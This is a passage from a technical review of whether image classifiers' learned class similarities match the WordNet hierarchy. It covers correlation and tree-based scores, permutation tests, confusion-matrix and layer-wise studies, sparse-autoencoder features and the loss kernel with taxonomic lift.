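Leaving out the centring gives the uncentred cosine. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) defines both versions and presents CKA as the uncentred one applied to centred matrices. Filus and Żarski use an uncentred cosine without the diagonal. They scale the remaining entries of each matrix to run from 0 to 1, multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the product of the two lists' Euclidean norms. With path similarity, the example scores 0.92. Because no entry is negative after scaling, the score can't be negative, and even unrelated matrices can score well above zero.

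### Comparing trees

A single correlation doesn't show where the network's similarities differ from WordNet's. Another method is to build a tree from the network's similarity matrix and compare it with WordNet's tree. Hierarchical clustering builds the tree by starting with each class in its own group and repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. With average linkage, the similarity of two groups is the average similarity over all pairs of classes with one from each group.

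In the example, clustering first joins the two dogs, the two birds, the two vehicles and the two pots, then joins dogs and birds at a similarity of 0.5. Vehicles have an average similarity of 0.15 to the animals and 0.1 to the pots, so they join the animals, and the pots join last. WordNet's tree has seven groups, counting the whole set. The network's tree reproduces six of them, but has "animals and vehicles" instead of "artifacts".

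The rule for joining groups can change the outcome. Complete linkage defines the similarity of two groups as that of their least similar pair, which here is 0.1 both for vehicles with animals and for vehicles with pots. The correct and incorrect trees are then tied, so the result depends on how the software breaks the tie. Horta and colleagues tried five linkage rules and report the best score for each network, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

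To compare trees on real classes, Horta and colleagues give each cluster the name of the WordNet concept it fits best and remove clusters without a name. Each remaining link is a claim such as "a German shepherd is a dog". Precision is the share of the network's links that WordNet also contains, and recall is the share of WordNet's links that the network's tree contains. The F-score combines them as twice the number of shared links divided by the sum of the two trees' link counts. In WordNet, German shepherd sits under "shepherd dog", so a direct link to "dog" counts as an error. They therefore also compute a more lenient version that accepts any ancestor.

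The cophenetic correlation is a standard measure of how well a clustering tree represents the similarities it was built from. The cophenetic similarity of two classes is the level at which clustering first puts them in the same group, which is 0.15 for corgi and truck. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these levels and the original similarities. In the example it is 0.99 even though the tree groups artifacts differently from WordNet, so a high value shows only that the network's similarities are tree-like.

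Malashin and colleagues use "cophenetic correlation coefficient" differently, to mean a plain Pearson correlation between the network's distances and WordNet's path lengths, without clustering. In the example, this correlation is 0.86. They also calculate the network's distances in an unusual way, from how much classes overlap among their nearest features rather than from class means.

| Score for the example network | Value |
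|---|---|
| Pearson, with path length | 0.86 |
| Pearson, with path similarity | 0.89 |
| Spearman, with either | 0.68 |
| Centred kernel alignment, with shared links | 0.96 |
| Uncentred cosine, with path similarity | 0.92 |
| Groups recovered by average linkage | 6 of 7 |
| Classical cophenetic correlation (network against its own tree) | 0.99 |

All seven figures describe the same network, so a 0.92 in one study and a 0.68 in another don't show that the first study's network agrees better with WordNet. Restricting the score to one part of the hierarchy also changes it. Among the four animals alone, the Pearson correlation with path length is 0.99, and among the four artifacts it rounds to 1.00. The missing artifact group is visible only in comparisons between artifacts and animals. Some other scores, such as taxonomic lift, use only each item's nearest neighbours rather than the whole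 matrix.

### Testing against chance

The 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes are not independent observations, because each class appears in 999 of them. If the beagle pictures happen to be unusually dark, all 999 similarities involving beagles may shift together. The usual standard error for a correlation of 0, here 1/√499,500 or about 0.0014, assumes independence. Under that assumption, a correlation of just 0.01 would be seven standard errors from zero and would have about a one in a trillion probability of arising by chance.

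The right test is the Mantel test, which randomly shuffles the class names while leaving the network's matrix intact. The row and column for "beagle" might become those for "teapot", for example. The correlation with WordNet is then recomputed. Repeating this thousands of times shows what correlations to expect if the names had nothing to do with the similarities. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real arrangement does.

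Shuffling the individual entries of the matrix is wrong because it breaks up the patterns that each class creates across its row and column. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which compared similarity matrices for neurons in monkeys, avoided this method because it gives an "implausibly easy null", and instead shuffled rows and columns together 10,000 times. For 438 neurons (95,703 pairs), the score that 5% of shuffles exceeded was as high as 0.032, depending on the matrices compared. If the pairs were independent, it would have been about 0.005.

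The eight-class example shows the same gap. The names can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but only 315 arrangements are distinct because many reorderings, such as swapping corgi and beagle, leave the tree unchanged. The true arrangement has the highest Pearson correlation with path length, so p = 1/315, or about 0.003. Shuffling the 28 entries separately would match or beat the true correlation only about once in 2.7 million tries. Both results are significant, but shuffling entries separately greatly exaggerates the evidence.

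The Mantel test, which is the correct one here, has little power with very few classes. Four classes can be arranged on a balanced tree in only three ways, so p can't fall below 0.33. In a course notebook, Luke Chang calls the test too conservative for small samples, but notes that simpler shuffling may give overly optimistic p-values. The low power matters for comparisons within small superclasses, but not for the full set of 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for AlexNet's correlation with WordNet but don't describe their test. The correlation is large enough that it would almost certainly be significant under either test.

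*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a score would change with a different set of conditions, which a p-value doesn't show. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new sample from the original conditions and recomputes the score. Here the conditions are classes, so it has to resample whole classes, not pairs of classes. This check is useful for ImageNet because of how its organisers chose the classes.

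The permutation test is also easy to pass. Passing shows only that the network's similarities are related to the class names, and blue skies behind birds might be enough to produce that relation. A network with random weights could pass if it preserved such differences in colour. Horta and colleagues therefore also ran their tree comparison on an untrained VGG-16. On CIFAR-100 it scored lower than all the trained networks, which is better evidence than a small p-value that training contributed to the agreement.

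## Agreement found in trained classifiers

Classifiers trained on flat labels agree with WordNet to some extent. The agreement appears in their mistakes, in the distances between their classes and in some individual features. It is much stronger near the top of the hierarchy than further down.

### Mistakes between related classes

The first large test came before neural networks took over image classification. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) used 9 million pictures in 10,184 ImageNet categories, half for training and half for testing. For one experiment, they kept only the 7,404 categories with no subcategories and arranged the confusion matrix in WordNet order, so that classes under the same hypernym were adjacent. If a classifier mostly confuses related classes, its errors form square blocks along the diagonal of this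 matrix.

The two largest blocks in the matrix roughly matched animals and artifacts, and smaller blocks appeared inside them at finer levels, for example among birds and among buildings. But the match was far from exact. The matrix was noisy and had faint crisscrossing stripes away from the diagonal, which means that the classifier also confused classes in quite different branches.

Deng and colleagues then checked whether WordNet predicts how hard a set of classes is to tell apart. They averaged the height of the least common ancestor over every pair of classes in the set, where a concept's height is the length of the longest path from it down to a class. The closer together the classes were in WordNet, the lower the accuracy. Accuracy on 200 random classes was more than three times as high as on 134 kinds of fungus, even though the fungus set had fewer classes. They compared only a handful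 of sets, but all four methods they tried put the sets in the same order of difficulty.

All four methods described each picture with hand-designed features, such as counts of small local patterns, and then applied a standard classifier rather than a neural network. Simple properties of the pictures therefore produce some agreement with WordNet, so a neural network's agreement can't all be due to the features it learns.

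Seven years later, Alsallakh and colleagues found the same two blocks, natural objects and artifacts, in neural networks, with more than 98% of errors inside them. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 50% would fall inside the blocks, since each block covers roughly half of the thousand classes. They sorted the rows and columns of the matrix by similarity, which tends to create blocks, but they found the same grouping when they put the classes in WordNet order instead. Each block also contained smaller blocks, which held most of the confusions.

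### How far off the mistakes are

Blocks show that errors stay within a branch but don't measure how far apart the confused classes are. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) scores ten ImageNet classifiers on the 50,000 validation images by the height of the least common ancestor of the true class and the predicted class. On this scale, mistaking a tabby for a tiger cat counts as 1, a hotdog for a bagel as 7, and a hotdog for a hook as 17.

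The published averages count correct guesses as 0, so dividing by the share of wrong guesses gives the average for mistakes alone. The same approach gives the average for all the wrong classes among a network's five best guesses. The table shows six of the ten networks.

| Network | Wrong first guesses | Height per wrong first guess | Height per wrong class in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 17.9% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
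| ResNet-50 | 19.6% | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.2% | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 32.3% | 8.1 | 7.8 |

The average mistake is therefore about as bad as calling a hotdog a bagel. More accurate networks make only slightly milder mistakes, which is consistent with Bertinetto and colleagues' finding that better classifiers mostly make fewer mistakes rather than milder ones.

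The last column tests finer agreement, because it covers classes that a network ranked highly but usually not first. Accuracy doesn't predict this agreement. ResNet-50 has one of the lowest error rates of the ten, yet its other predictions are the furthest from the true class. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* attributes this to overconfidence, meaning that ResNet-50 puts too much probability on its first prediction and spreads the rest in a way that bears little relation to the hierarchy.

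Some guesses are reasonable, though, even when they are far from the label in WordNet. One validation picture labeled "vizsla", a breed of dog, shows a moped about as prominently as the dog. The two classes are very far apart in WordNet, but ConvNeXt-Tiny gave "moped" a probability of 0.137 because the picture contains one, not because the network represents the two classes as similar.

### Mistakes without an object

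Backgrounds can also bias errors towards related classes. Bersch and colleagues removed the labelled object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with plausible scenery and ran 35 models on the edited images. Six representative models still picked the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Across all 35 models, 25.5% of the wrong answers were among the 25 nearest neighbours of the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the class labels across the backgrounds. The ratio between the two figures ranged from 7.2 to 10.9 across individual models. The models probably associate a background such as water with aquatic animals in general, so they predict one of those animals when the object is missing.

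Bersch and colleagues ranked neighbours by the similarity of class templates, averaged over ten classifiers. Similar templates give similar scores, so wrong answers should fall near the true class on this measure almost by definition. The result is therefore not direct evidence of agreement with WordNet, but it is useful as a warning about confusion matrices. A network may confuse two kinds of fish because they look alike or because both live in water.

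### Distances in GoogLeNet

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared all pairs of classes, including those that a network never confuses, using GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. They ran 20,000 validation pictures through it and recorded more than a million activations per picture from 27 of its layers. They then averaged the activations over each class, rescaled them so that no layer dominated, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of classes.

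They calculated a separate correlation for each class rather than one over all pairs. For "beagle", they ranked the other 999 classes by their similarity to beagle in GoogLeNet and again by their similarity in WordNet, then took the Spearman correlation of the two rankings. Most of the correlations lie between 0.4 and 0.6 under each of the nine WordNet settings. The averages of 0.44 to 0.49 are therefore typical of most classes, not the result of combining near-perfect matches with classes that don't match at all.

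Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call this a strong correlation for a ranking of 999 items, but separating animals from non-animals could produce a strong correlation by itself. If a network ranked every animal closer to beagle than every non-animal, but ordered the classes within each group randomly, its correlation with Resnik similarity would be about 0.8, because Resnik similarity gives most of the non-animals the same score. GoogLeNet averages 0.49 on that measure, which could come entirely from an imperfect separation of the two groups.

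Other evidence from the same study suggests that the agreement goes beyond a split between living and non-living things. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map that preserves the distances between classes as well as possible. A gap divides living things from everything else, with a few exceptions such as lobster, dragonfly and baseball player. The 118 dog classes lie close together, even though a Chihuahua and a Great Dane don't look much alike. Wheeled vehicles form a looser group, with the snowmobile far from the others. Both groups are at a middle level of WordNet. However, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues chose which groups to highlight, and a two-dimensional map distorts many distances.

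They also chose some processing steps by trying alternatives and keeping those that gave the highest correlations with WordNet, so the reported correlations are probably a bit high. For example, rescaling each layer after averaging made a large difference, while using cosine instead of Euclidean distance made little.

### Taxonomies extracted from VGG and ResNet

A matrix alone is not enough to test nesting, which requires a tree. Horta and colleagues extracted trees from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and compared the links with WordNet's. The table gives their F-scores on ImageNet, first for direct links and then with all ancestors counted. Each cell has two scores, one for each way they computed class vectors.

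| Network | Direct links | All ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.47 and 0.44 | 0.41 and 0.34 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.48 and 0.50 | 0.41 and 0.40 |
| ResNet-152, trained with the hierarchy | 0.49 and 0.53 | 0.43 and 0.46 |

The untrained network's score on direct links is surprisingly high, about half that of the trained ones. This is probably because the naming step selects the best match between clusters and WordNet concepts, which produces some matches even in a meaningless tree. The score for all ancestors is more informative because a high score requires a tree to place a class correctly at several levels at once, such as a German shepherd under dog, mammal and vertebrate. The untrained network scores almost nothing on this measure, while the trained ones reach 0.34 to 0.41.

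The last row suggests that the method's maximum score is well below 1, so scores around 0.4 may not be as low as they look. The network in that row learned from a hierarchy, through extra branches that Horta and colleagues trained to predict the broader groups, but it scores only 0.43 to 0.46. Either this training had little effect on the network's representations or, more likely, clustering and naming lose much of the hierarchical structure in them.

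On CIFAR-100, the gap between trained and untrained networks is narrower. The untrained VGG-16 scores 0.13 for all ancestors, while the trained one scores 0.24 and 0.28, and ResNet-18 scores 0.34 and 0.38. Horta and colleagues suggest that both the dataset and the network's depth matter, though on ImageNet they found no statistically significant difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

An F-score for a whole tree does not show which parts of the tree are correct. Horta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a network might match WordNet well for dogs and badly for primates.

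### AlexNet's living things and artifacts

Huang and colleagues found that similarities between class means in AlexNet's last layer correlated with Wu-Palmer similarity at 0.56 over all classes, 0.70 among living things and 0.41 among artifacts.

The correlation of 0.70 can't come from separating living things from artifacts, so it must reflect structure within the living things, although that may largely mean separating the many dogs from the rest. The correlation among artifacts is much weaker, at 0.41, which accounts for only about 17% of the variance. One plausible explanation is that biological relatives tend to share a body plan, whereas WordNet often groups artifacts by what they are for, and a group such as "device" can include objects of almost any shape.

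Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with VGG-11, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. These networks have 11 to 101 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, but their class similarities all had correlations above 0.89 with AlexNet's. The networks' class similarities thus match each other far more closely than any of them is likely to match WordNet. If AlexNet's mismatch with WordNet were just noise, the other networks would not reproduce it so closely. They seem to organise the classes in a similar way, which WordNet describes only in part.

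All six networks learned from the same pictures and labels, so a network trained on different data might not arrive at the same organisation. Huang and colleagues also computed all the class means from the same 50 validation pictures per class, so any peculiarities of those pictures affected every network's means alike.

### Agreement by layer

In AlexNet, agreement with WordNet mostly grows from one layer to the next:

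| AlexNet layer | Correlation with Wu-Palmer similarity |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 0.41 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 0.53 |
| Last layer | 0.56 |

The first layer has an agreement of 0.21 but responds only to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, so low-level properties of the pictures seem to account for some of the agreement. The large jump comes at the third layer. According to Huang and colleagues, coarse structure, such as the split between living things and artifacts, appears in lower layers, while finer groups are prominent only in higher ones. Alsallakh and colleagues describe a similar order for individual feature detectors, which already separate large groups of classes quite well in early layers and specialise in single classes in later ones.

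In GoogLeNet, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for the earliest modules they used, 0.46 for the middle ones and 0.41 for the last ones. So both networks agree with WordNet least in their early layers, but GoogLeNet's agreement peaks before the end. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues' last layer contains the class scores, while Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked only at layers before those. A network's final features may also discard some of what related classes have in common, because they are used to tell such classes apart.

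### Agreement after one pass through the pictures

Huang and colleagues also trained an AlexNet from scratch for 50 epochs, or passes through all the training pictures. After the first epoch, the network labelled only 8.9% of validation pictures correctly, yet its correlation with WordNet was already 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.56 of the fully trained public AlexNet. Accuracy took at least 40 epochs to reach its final level of about 51%.

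They used their 19 superclasses to find out which level of the hierarchy had formed so early. For the coarse level, they averaged the similarities between each pair of superclasses and compared these averages with WordNet's. For the fine level, they calculated the correlation among the classes within each superclass and took the mean of the 19 results.

The coarse correlation levelled off at 0.65 within the first epoch, while the fine correlation took about 40 epochs to level off, at only 0.38. This explains how a network that was wrong 91% of the time could have such a high overall score. It already separated broad categories such as birds and furniture, and a correlation over all pairs mostly measures that separation.

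Huang and colleagues compare this order with that in infants, who can tell animals from vehicles at seven months but not dogs from cats until eleven. The resemblance is suggestive but loose, since many learning systems would learn large differences before small ones.

### One object per picture

Related objects often appear together, like a cup and a saucer, or in similar surroundings. If a network represents a class partly through what else is in the picture, related classes will have similar representations for that reason alone. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained another AlexNet on 544,546 ImageNet pictures in which people had drawn rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the objects. They kept one box per picture, chosen at random if there were several, and painted everything outside it white.

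This AlexNet reached 46.7% accuracy, a little lower than the original AlexNet, probably because it had fewer than half as many training pictures. Its class similarities correlated at 0.83 with the original's and developed in much the same way during training. Huang and colleagues conclude that objects appearing together is not critical to these similarities.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the structure depends mainly on neighbouring objects. It is less conclusive about backgrounds, because a rectangular box around a fish still includes some water. The 0.83 correlation is with another network, not with WordNet, so the part of the structure that changed may or may not be the part that matched WordNet.

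### Training on 2 or 19 superclasses

In a last experiment, Huang and colleagues trained AlexNets on broader categories. One learned to sort about 1.1 million pictures from 866 classes into living things and artifacts, with 94.7% accuracy. A second learned 19 superclasses, including narrower ones such as canine, feline and primate, and reached 68.7%. Both networks needed an extra output layer, so Huang and colleagues also added one to a network with the usual 1,000 classes. The addition barely affected its similarities, which correlated above 0.90 with the original AlexNet's in every layer.

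They then compared how the networks represented the original fine classes, which the first two networks had not been given as labels. In the layer that produces the class scores in an ordinary AlexNet, the similarities in the 19-superclass network correlated at 0.89 with those in the 1,000-class network, and the similarities in the two-group network correlated at 0.65. Both correlations are again between networks, not with WordNet.

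The network reached a correlation of 0.65 after learning a single distinction because that distinction is the largest one in the data. Huang and colleagues report that the nested groups inside living things and artifacts had almost vanished from this layer. With 19 superclasses, the groups were less distinct than in the original network, but still present.

In the first four layers, by contrast, the labels made little difference. Both networks had correlations above 0.89 with the 1,000-class network in those layers and diverged only in later ones. AlexNet's fourth layer already has a correlation of 0.51 with WordNet, so most of the overall agreement seems to exist before the particular labels have a large effect. The fine labels mainly affect whether the finer groups remain at the end of the network.

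### Superclasses in sparse-autoencoder features

All these studies compare whole vectors of activations. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead searches DINOv2, the network trained without labels, for single features that respond to exactly the classes under one WordNet concept. DINOv2 is not a classifier, so the results show what a vision network can represent, but not what training on ImageNet's labels produces.

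A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Given activations x, it computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and then tries to rebuild x from z. With x̂ as the rebuilt vector, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so most features stay at 0 for any given picture. This is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing. Olson and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 12,288 features for each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the vector in which DINOv2 collects information about the whole picture.

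Each feature is matched to the most specific WordNet concept that contains all the ImageNet classes that activate it. The feature's coverage is the number of classes that activate it divided by the number of ImageNet classes under that concept. For example, one feature at layer 24 responds to seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, so its coverage is 7/59, or 0.119. A coverage of 1 means the feature responds to every class under the concept and to no others.

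Most features at layer 24 respond either to a single class, which automatically gives a coverage of 1, or to many unrelated classes. At layer 36, by contrast, 90 features respond to more than one class and have a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. In the earliest layers, the vector carries almost no information about the image. These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that early layers match the hierarchy better.

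These 90 features are clear examples of superclasses inside a network, but they make up less than 1% of the features in that layer. The superclasses that Olson and colleagues name are also small. The whale feature, for instance, needs to respond to only two classes, the killer whale and the grey whale, which look similar anyway. Without a comparison against random features or an untrained network, it is hard to judge how many such matches would occur by chance.

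Coverage can be low even when a feature responds almost only to one large group. If a feature responded to all 59 bird classes and one truck class, the most specific concept containing them all would be "whole", which has more than 900 ImageNet classes under it. The feature's coverage would drop from 1 to less than 0.07. Features for large groups such as birds or mammals could therefore exist and still get low scores.

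### Support for the three claims

There is very strong evidence that networks separate animals from artifacts. When they misclassify an image, 98% of the errors stay within the same group, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the same division appears in every type of network tested.

Support for nested groups is reasonable among living things and weaker among artifacts. The best evidence is the correlation of 0.70 within the living-things branch and the gap between trained and untrained networks in Horta and colleagues' trees, since the top-level split alone could not produce either.

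Within the 19 superclasses, AlexNet's distances have an average correlation of only 0.38 with WordNet's, so WordNet is a poor guide to which two birds or two tools a network will represent as most alike.

A second experiment by Bersch and colleagues also suggests that WordNet's distances don't match the networks' own. They pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other classes, making more than 950,000 pictures, and measured how accuracy changed with the distance between the object's class and the background's original class. With distances from class templates, average accuracy fell steadily, by 14.5 percentage points from the nearest classes to the furthest. With WordNet path lengths, it fell at first and then rose again for the most distant pairs. If the two sets of distances matched, both curves should have had the same shape. But distances based on how similar the classes' pictures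 look didn't give a steady decline either, so the mismatch is not peculiar to WordNet.

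## Similarity measured by perturbing the weights

The comparisons so far use the activations, templates or errors of a fixed trained network. The loss kernel, which Adam and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how the loss on each image changes when the weights change slightly. They randomly nudge the trained weights many times, favouring nudges that keep the average loss low, and record the loss on every image after each one. Two images count as similar if their losses rise and fall together. For example, a nudge that damages whatever the network uses to detect floppy ears should raise the loss on beagles and bassets but not on teapots.

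One motivation for the loss kernel is that many different weight settings produce the same network. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged, so the size of a single weight means little. The loss kernel doesn't read individual weights, but this rescaling would still change it somewhat, because noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more than large ones. Adam and colleagues hope that a version defined for unlimited data would not have this flaw.

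### Covariance and correlation

If ℓ(x; w) is the loss on image x with weights w, the loss kernel is the covariance of two images' losses over the perturbed weights. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1:

K(x, y) = Cov[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(y; w)]

R(x, y) = K(x, y) / √[K(x, x) × K(y, y)]

Here is an invented example with three images and four perturbed networks:

| Perturbed network | Loss on beagle | Loss on corgi | Loss on teapot |
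|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The beagle and corgi losses have a covariance of 0.093 and a correlation of 0.99. Both have a correlation of 0 with the teapot loss. Correlation is usually more useful for finding neighbours, because an image whose loss varies widely can have large covariances with many other images.

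### Sampling the weights

The perturbed weights come from a probability distribution with two factors:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ × L(w)) × exp(−(γ/2) × ‖w − w\*‖²)

L(w) is the average loss over the n training images, and w\* is the trained weights. The first factor is larger for weights with a lower loss. With nβ = 20, the setting for ImageNet, raising the average loss by 0.05 divides this factor by e, about 2.7. The second factor keeps the weights near w\*, and the localisation setting γ controls how tightly. If the loss had no influence, then with γ = 4,000 each weight would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√4,000, or about 0.016.

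Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, since a network has millions of weights. The usual approximation is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary training with noise and a pull back to the starting point. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the same sampler to estimate how training images affect a network's predictions, and write each step as

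new w = w − (ε/2) × [nβ × g + γ(w − w\*)] + noise

where g is the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch and ε is the step size. For ImageNet, with ε = 0.00005, the procedure was:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Pick 256 random training images and compute the gradient of their average loss.
3. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Move them 10% of the way back towards their trained values (10% is εγ/2).
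5. Add random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of √ε, or about 0.007.
6. Run the images of interest through the perturbed network and record their losses.

Adam and colleagues repeated this in 15 separate chains. They discarded the first 100 steps of each chain and kept the next 500, which gave 7,500 perturbed networks. Computing the loss of every network on 10,000 validation images, 75 million losses in total, took about three hours on four A100 GPUs.

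If the 7,500 draws were independent, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.01. The real error is larger because each draw starts from the previous one. The choice of sampler also matters. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested samplers on simple networks for which they could calculate a related quantity exactly, and found that samplers with a separate step size for each weight did better.

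### A test with two kinds of arithmetic

If two groups of inputs depend on entirely separate weights, the distribution above splits into two independent parts, so the covariance between the groups is zero. The small network trained on addition and division modulo 97 roughly matched this prediction. Covariances between addition and division problems were concentrated near zero, while those within each task were often much larger. Divisions of zero, which always give zero, formed a small separate cluster.

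However, the test was fairly easy because each task had its own input symbols, so the weights that represent those symbols were separate from the start. ImageNet classes, by contrast, share nearly all of a network's weights.

### A map of 10,000 images

For ImageNet, Adam and colleagues used Inception-v1 (also called GoogLeNet). They converted each correlation R into a distance, 1 − R, and drew a map with UMAP, which is designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours.

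The map has two main areas, animals and things, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs and primates have adjacent regions, followed by birds. Diapsids (the group that includes lizards and snakes), crustaceans, musical instruments and vehicles also have separate regions. When its classes are in WordNet order, the full correlation matrix has blocks similar to those in the matrix of WordNet distances, which supports the idea that the classes form nested groups.

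The nearest neighbours of individual images follow the WordNet hierarchy less closely, because the kernel reflects visual resemblance as well as taxonomy. A fluffy fur coat has fluffy animals among its neighbours, although WordNet puts coats and animals in different main branches. Other neighbours share a shape, colour or layout, as with round objects, electronics on a white background and cluttered rooms.

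An untrained Inception-v1 produced a map with no visible structure apart from a few outliers, and broad groups appeared before finer ones during training. So the structure in the final map doesn't come only from the pictures and the sampling method. This baseline is only visual, though, and a lift score for the untrained network, using the measure defined below, would be stronger evidence.

### Why images with the same label correlate

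At some settings, noise in the final layer makes the losses on all images with the same label rise or fall together, whatever the images show. Adam and colleagues found that ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every image's label. To exclude this correlation, they don't allow two images with the same label to be neighbours on the map or in the lift scores.

A short calculation shows why the effect is so strong. For small perturbations, the final layer's contribution to the covariance of two images is proportional to

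(h · h′) × [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)]

where h and h′ are the two images' activations before the final layer, p and p′ are the predicted probabilities, and y and y′ are the labels, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. An untrained network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001. The second bracket is then about 1 for two images with the same label and about −0.001 for two with different labels. The labels alone determine this difference, so the network needn't have learned anything.

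Excluding same-label pairs removes this problem, but the final layer still affects pairs with different labels in a trained network. Suppose that a network gives each image's true class a probability of 0.6 and one wrong class 0.4:

| First image | Second image | Second bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Corgi, mistaken for beagle | Corgi, mistaken for beagle | 0.32 |
| Corgi, mistaken for beagle | Husky, mistaken for beagle | 0.16 |
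| Corgi, mistaken for beagle | Beagle, mistaken for corgi | −0.32 |
| Corgi, mistaken for beagle | Teapot, mistaken for coffeepot | 0 |

Images that share a likely wrong answer get a positive contribution to their similarity. This reflects a real property of the trained network, but a confusion matrix gives much the same information. Two classes that the network mainly confuses with each other, such as beagles and corgis, get a negative contribution, because raising the beagle score improves predictions on beagles and worsens them on corgis. Earlier layers can outweigh this if the network uses the same features to recognize both breeds.

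The loss kernel can thus give a low or even negative similarity to two classes that look almost alike. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned the properties of a few animals and plants. The covariance between dog and sparrow was positive while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but negative while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. On Inception-v1, Kreer and colleagues found that lemons and oranges had positively correlated losses under their sampling method, but a method based on gradients and curvature gave the opposite sign. They suggest that both could be right, with one method reflecting what fruits have in common and the other what separates them.

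### Taxonomic lift

To put a number on the agreement, Adam and colleagues took each image as a query and found its 30 nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the highest correlations. Taxonomic lift is how much more often these neighbours share a WordNet ancestor with the query than the base rate predicts. For queries whose class is at depth d, and ancestors at depth d′, it is

Lift(d, d′) = P(query and neighbour share an ancestor at depth d′, given a query at depth d) / P(two images share an ancestor at depth d′)

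If 40% of neighbours share an ancestor with the query at a given depth, compared with 10% of all pairs, the lift is 4. A lift of 1 means the neighbours are no more related to the query than random images are.

Lift uses only the closest neighbours, so it tests whether related images are near each other, but not whether the network orders more distant classes as WordNet does.

Adam and colleagues report that lift is higher for queries from deeper classes. They also report that lift peaks for ancestors at intermediate depths and falls towards the top of the hierarchy and towards the individual classes.

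The second pattern, the peak in lift at the middle levels, follows at least partly from the arithmetic. Every pair shares the top concept, so lift there is exactly 1. If a level divided ImageNet into 398 animals, 522 artifacts and one group of 80 other classes, two random images would fall in the same group about 44% of the time, so even perfect neighbours would give a lift of only 2.3. Near the individual classes, the sample size limits lift. A sample of 10,000 images has about ten per class, so an image of a killer whale has only about ten images of grey whales available as neighbours. At most about a third of its 30 neighbours could share the ancestor "whale", however good the kernel was. The peak is therefore not good evidence that the network represents intermediate levels best.

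### Whether crowded branches raise the lift

WordNet's branches end at very different depths, so Adam and colleagues group the queries by depth to keep this from distorting the results. In the printed formula, however, only the numerator depends on the query's depth. The denominator is the base rate for all pairs in the dataset, including pairs with classes too shallow to have an ancestor at that depth.

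This can matter a lot for dogs. With 120 breeds among the 1,000 classes, about 1.4% of all pairs are two dogs, but for a dog query, about 12% of the other classes are dogs. Suppose dogs are the only classes with a shared ancestor at some depth, and a network picks neighbours at random. The printed formula then gives dog queries a lift of 12/1.4, or about 8, when it should be 1. If other groups at the same depth doubled the base rate, the lift would still be about 4.

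So crowded deep branches can raise the lift of deep queries even if the network contributes nothing. Calculating the base rate from queries at the same depth corrects this by bringing the lift for random neighbours back to 1. If the published curves follow the printed formula, the increase in lift with query depth can't be taken as evidence that networks organise specific classes more taxonomically. Some of the lift above 1 for deep queries could also be an artefact, though this wouldn't explain the separate groups on the map.

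WordNet's two routes from "dog" to the top add another complication, since the choice of route determines which curve each dog breed contributes to.

### Loose and tight sampling

The localisation setting γ strongly affects which images are neighbours. Adam and colleagues varied it in a separate experiment with five chains of 1,200 draws. They measured lift for WordNet concepts and for colour groups, which they formed from each image's average red, green and blue values.

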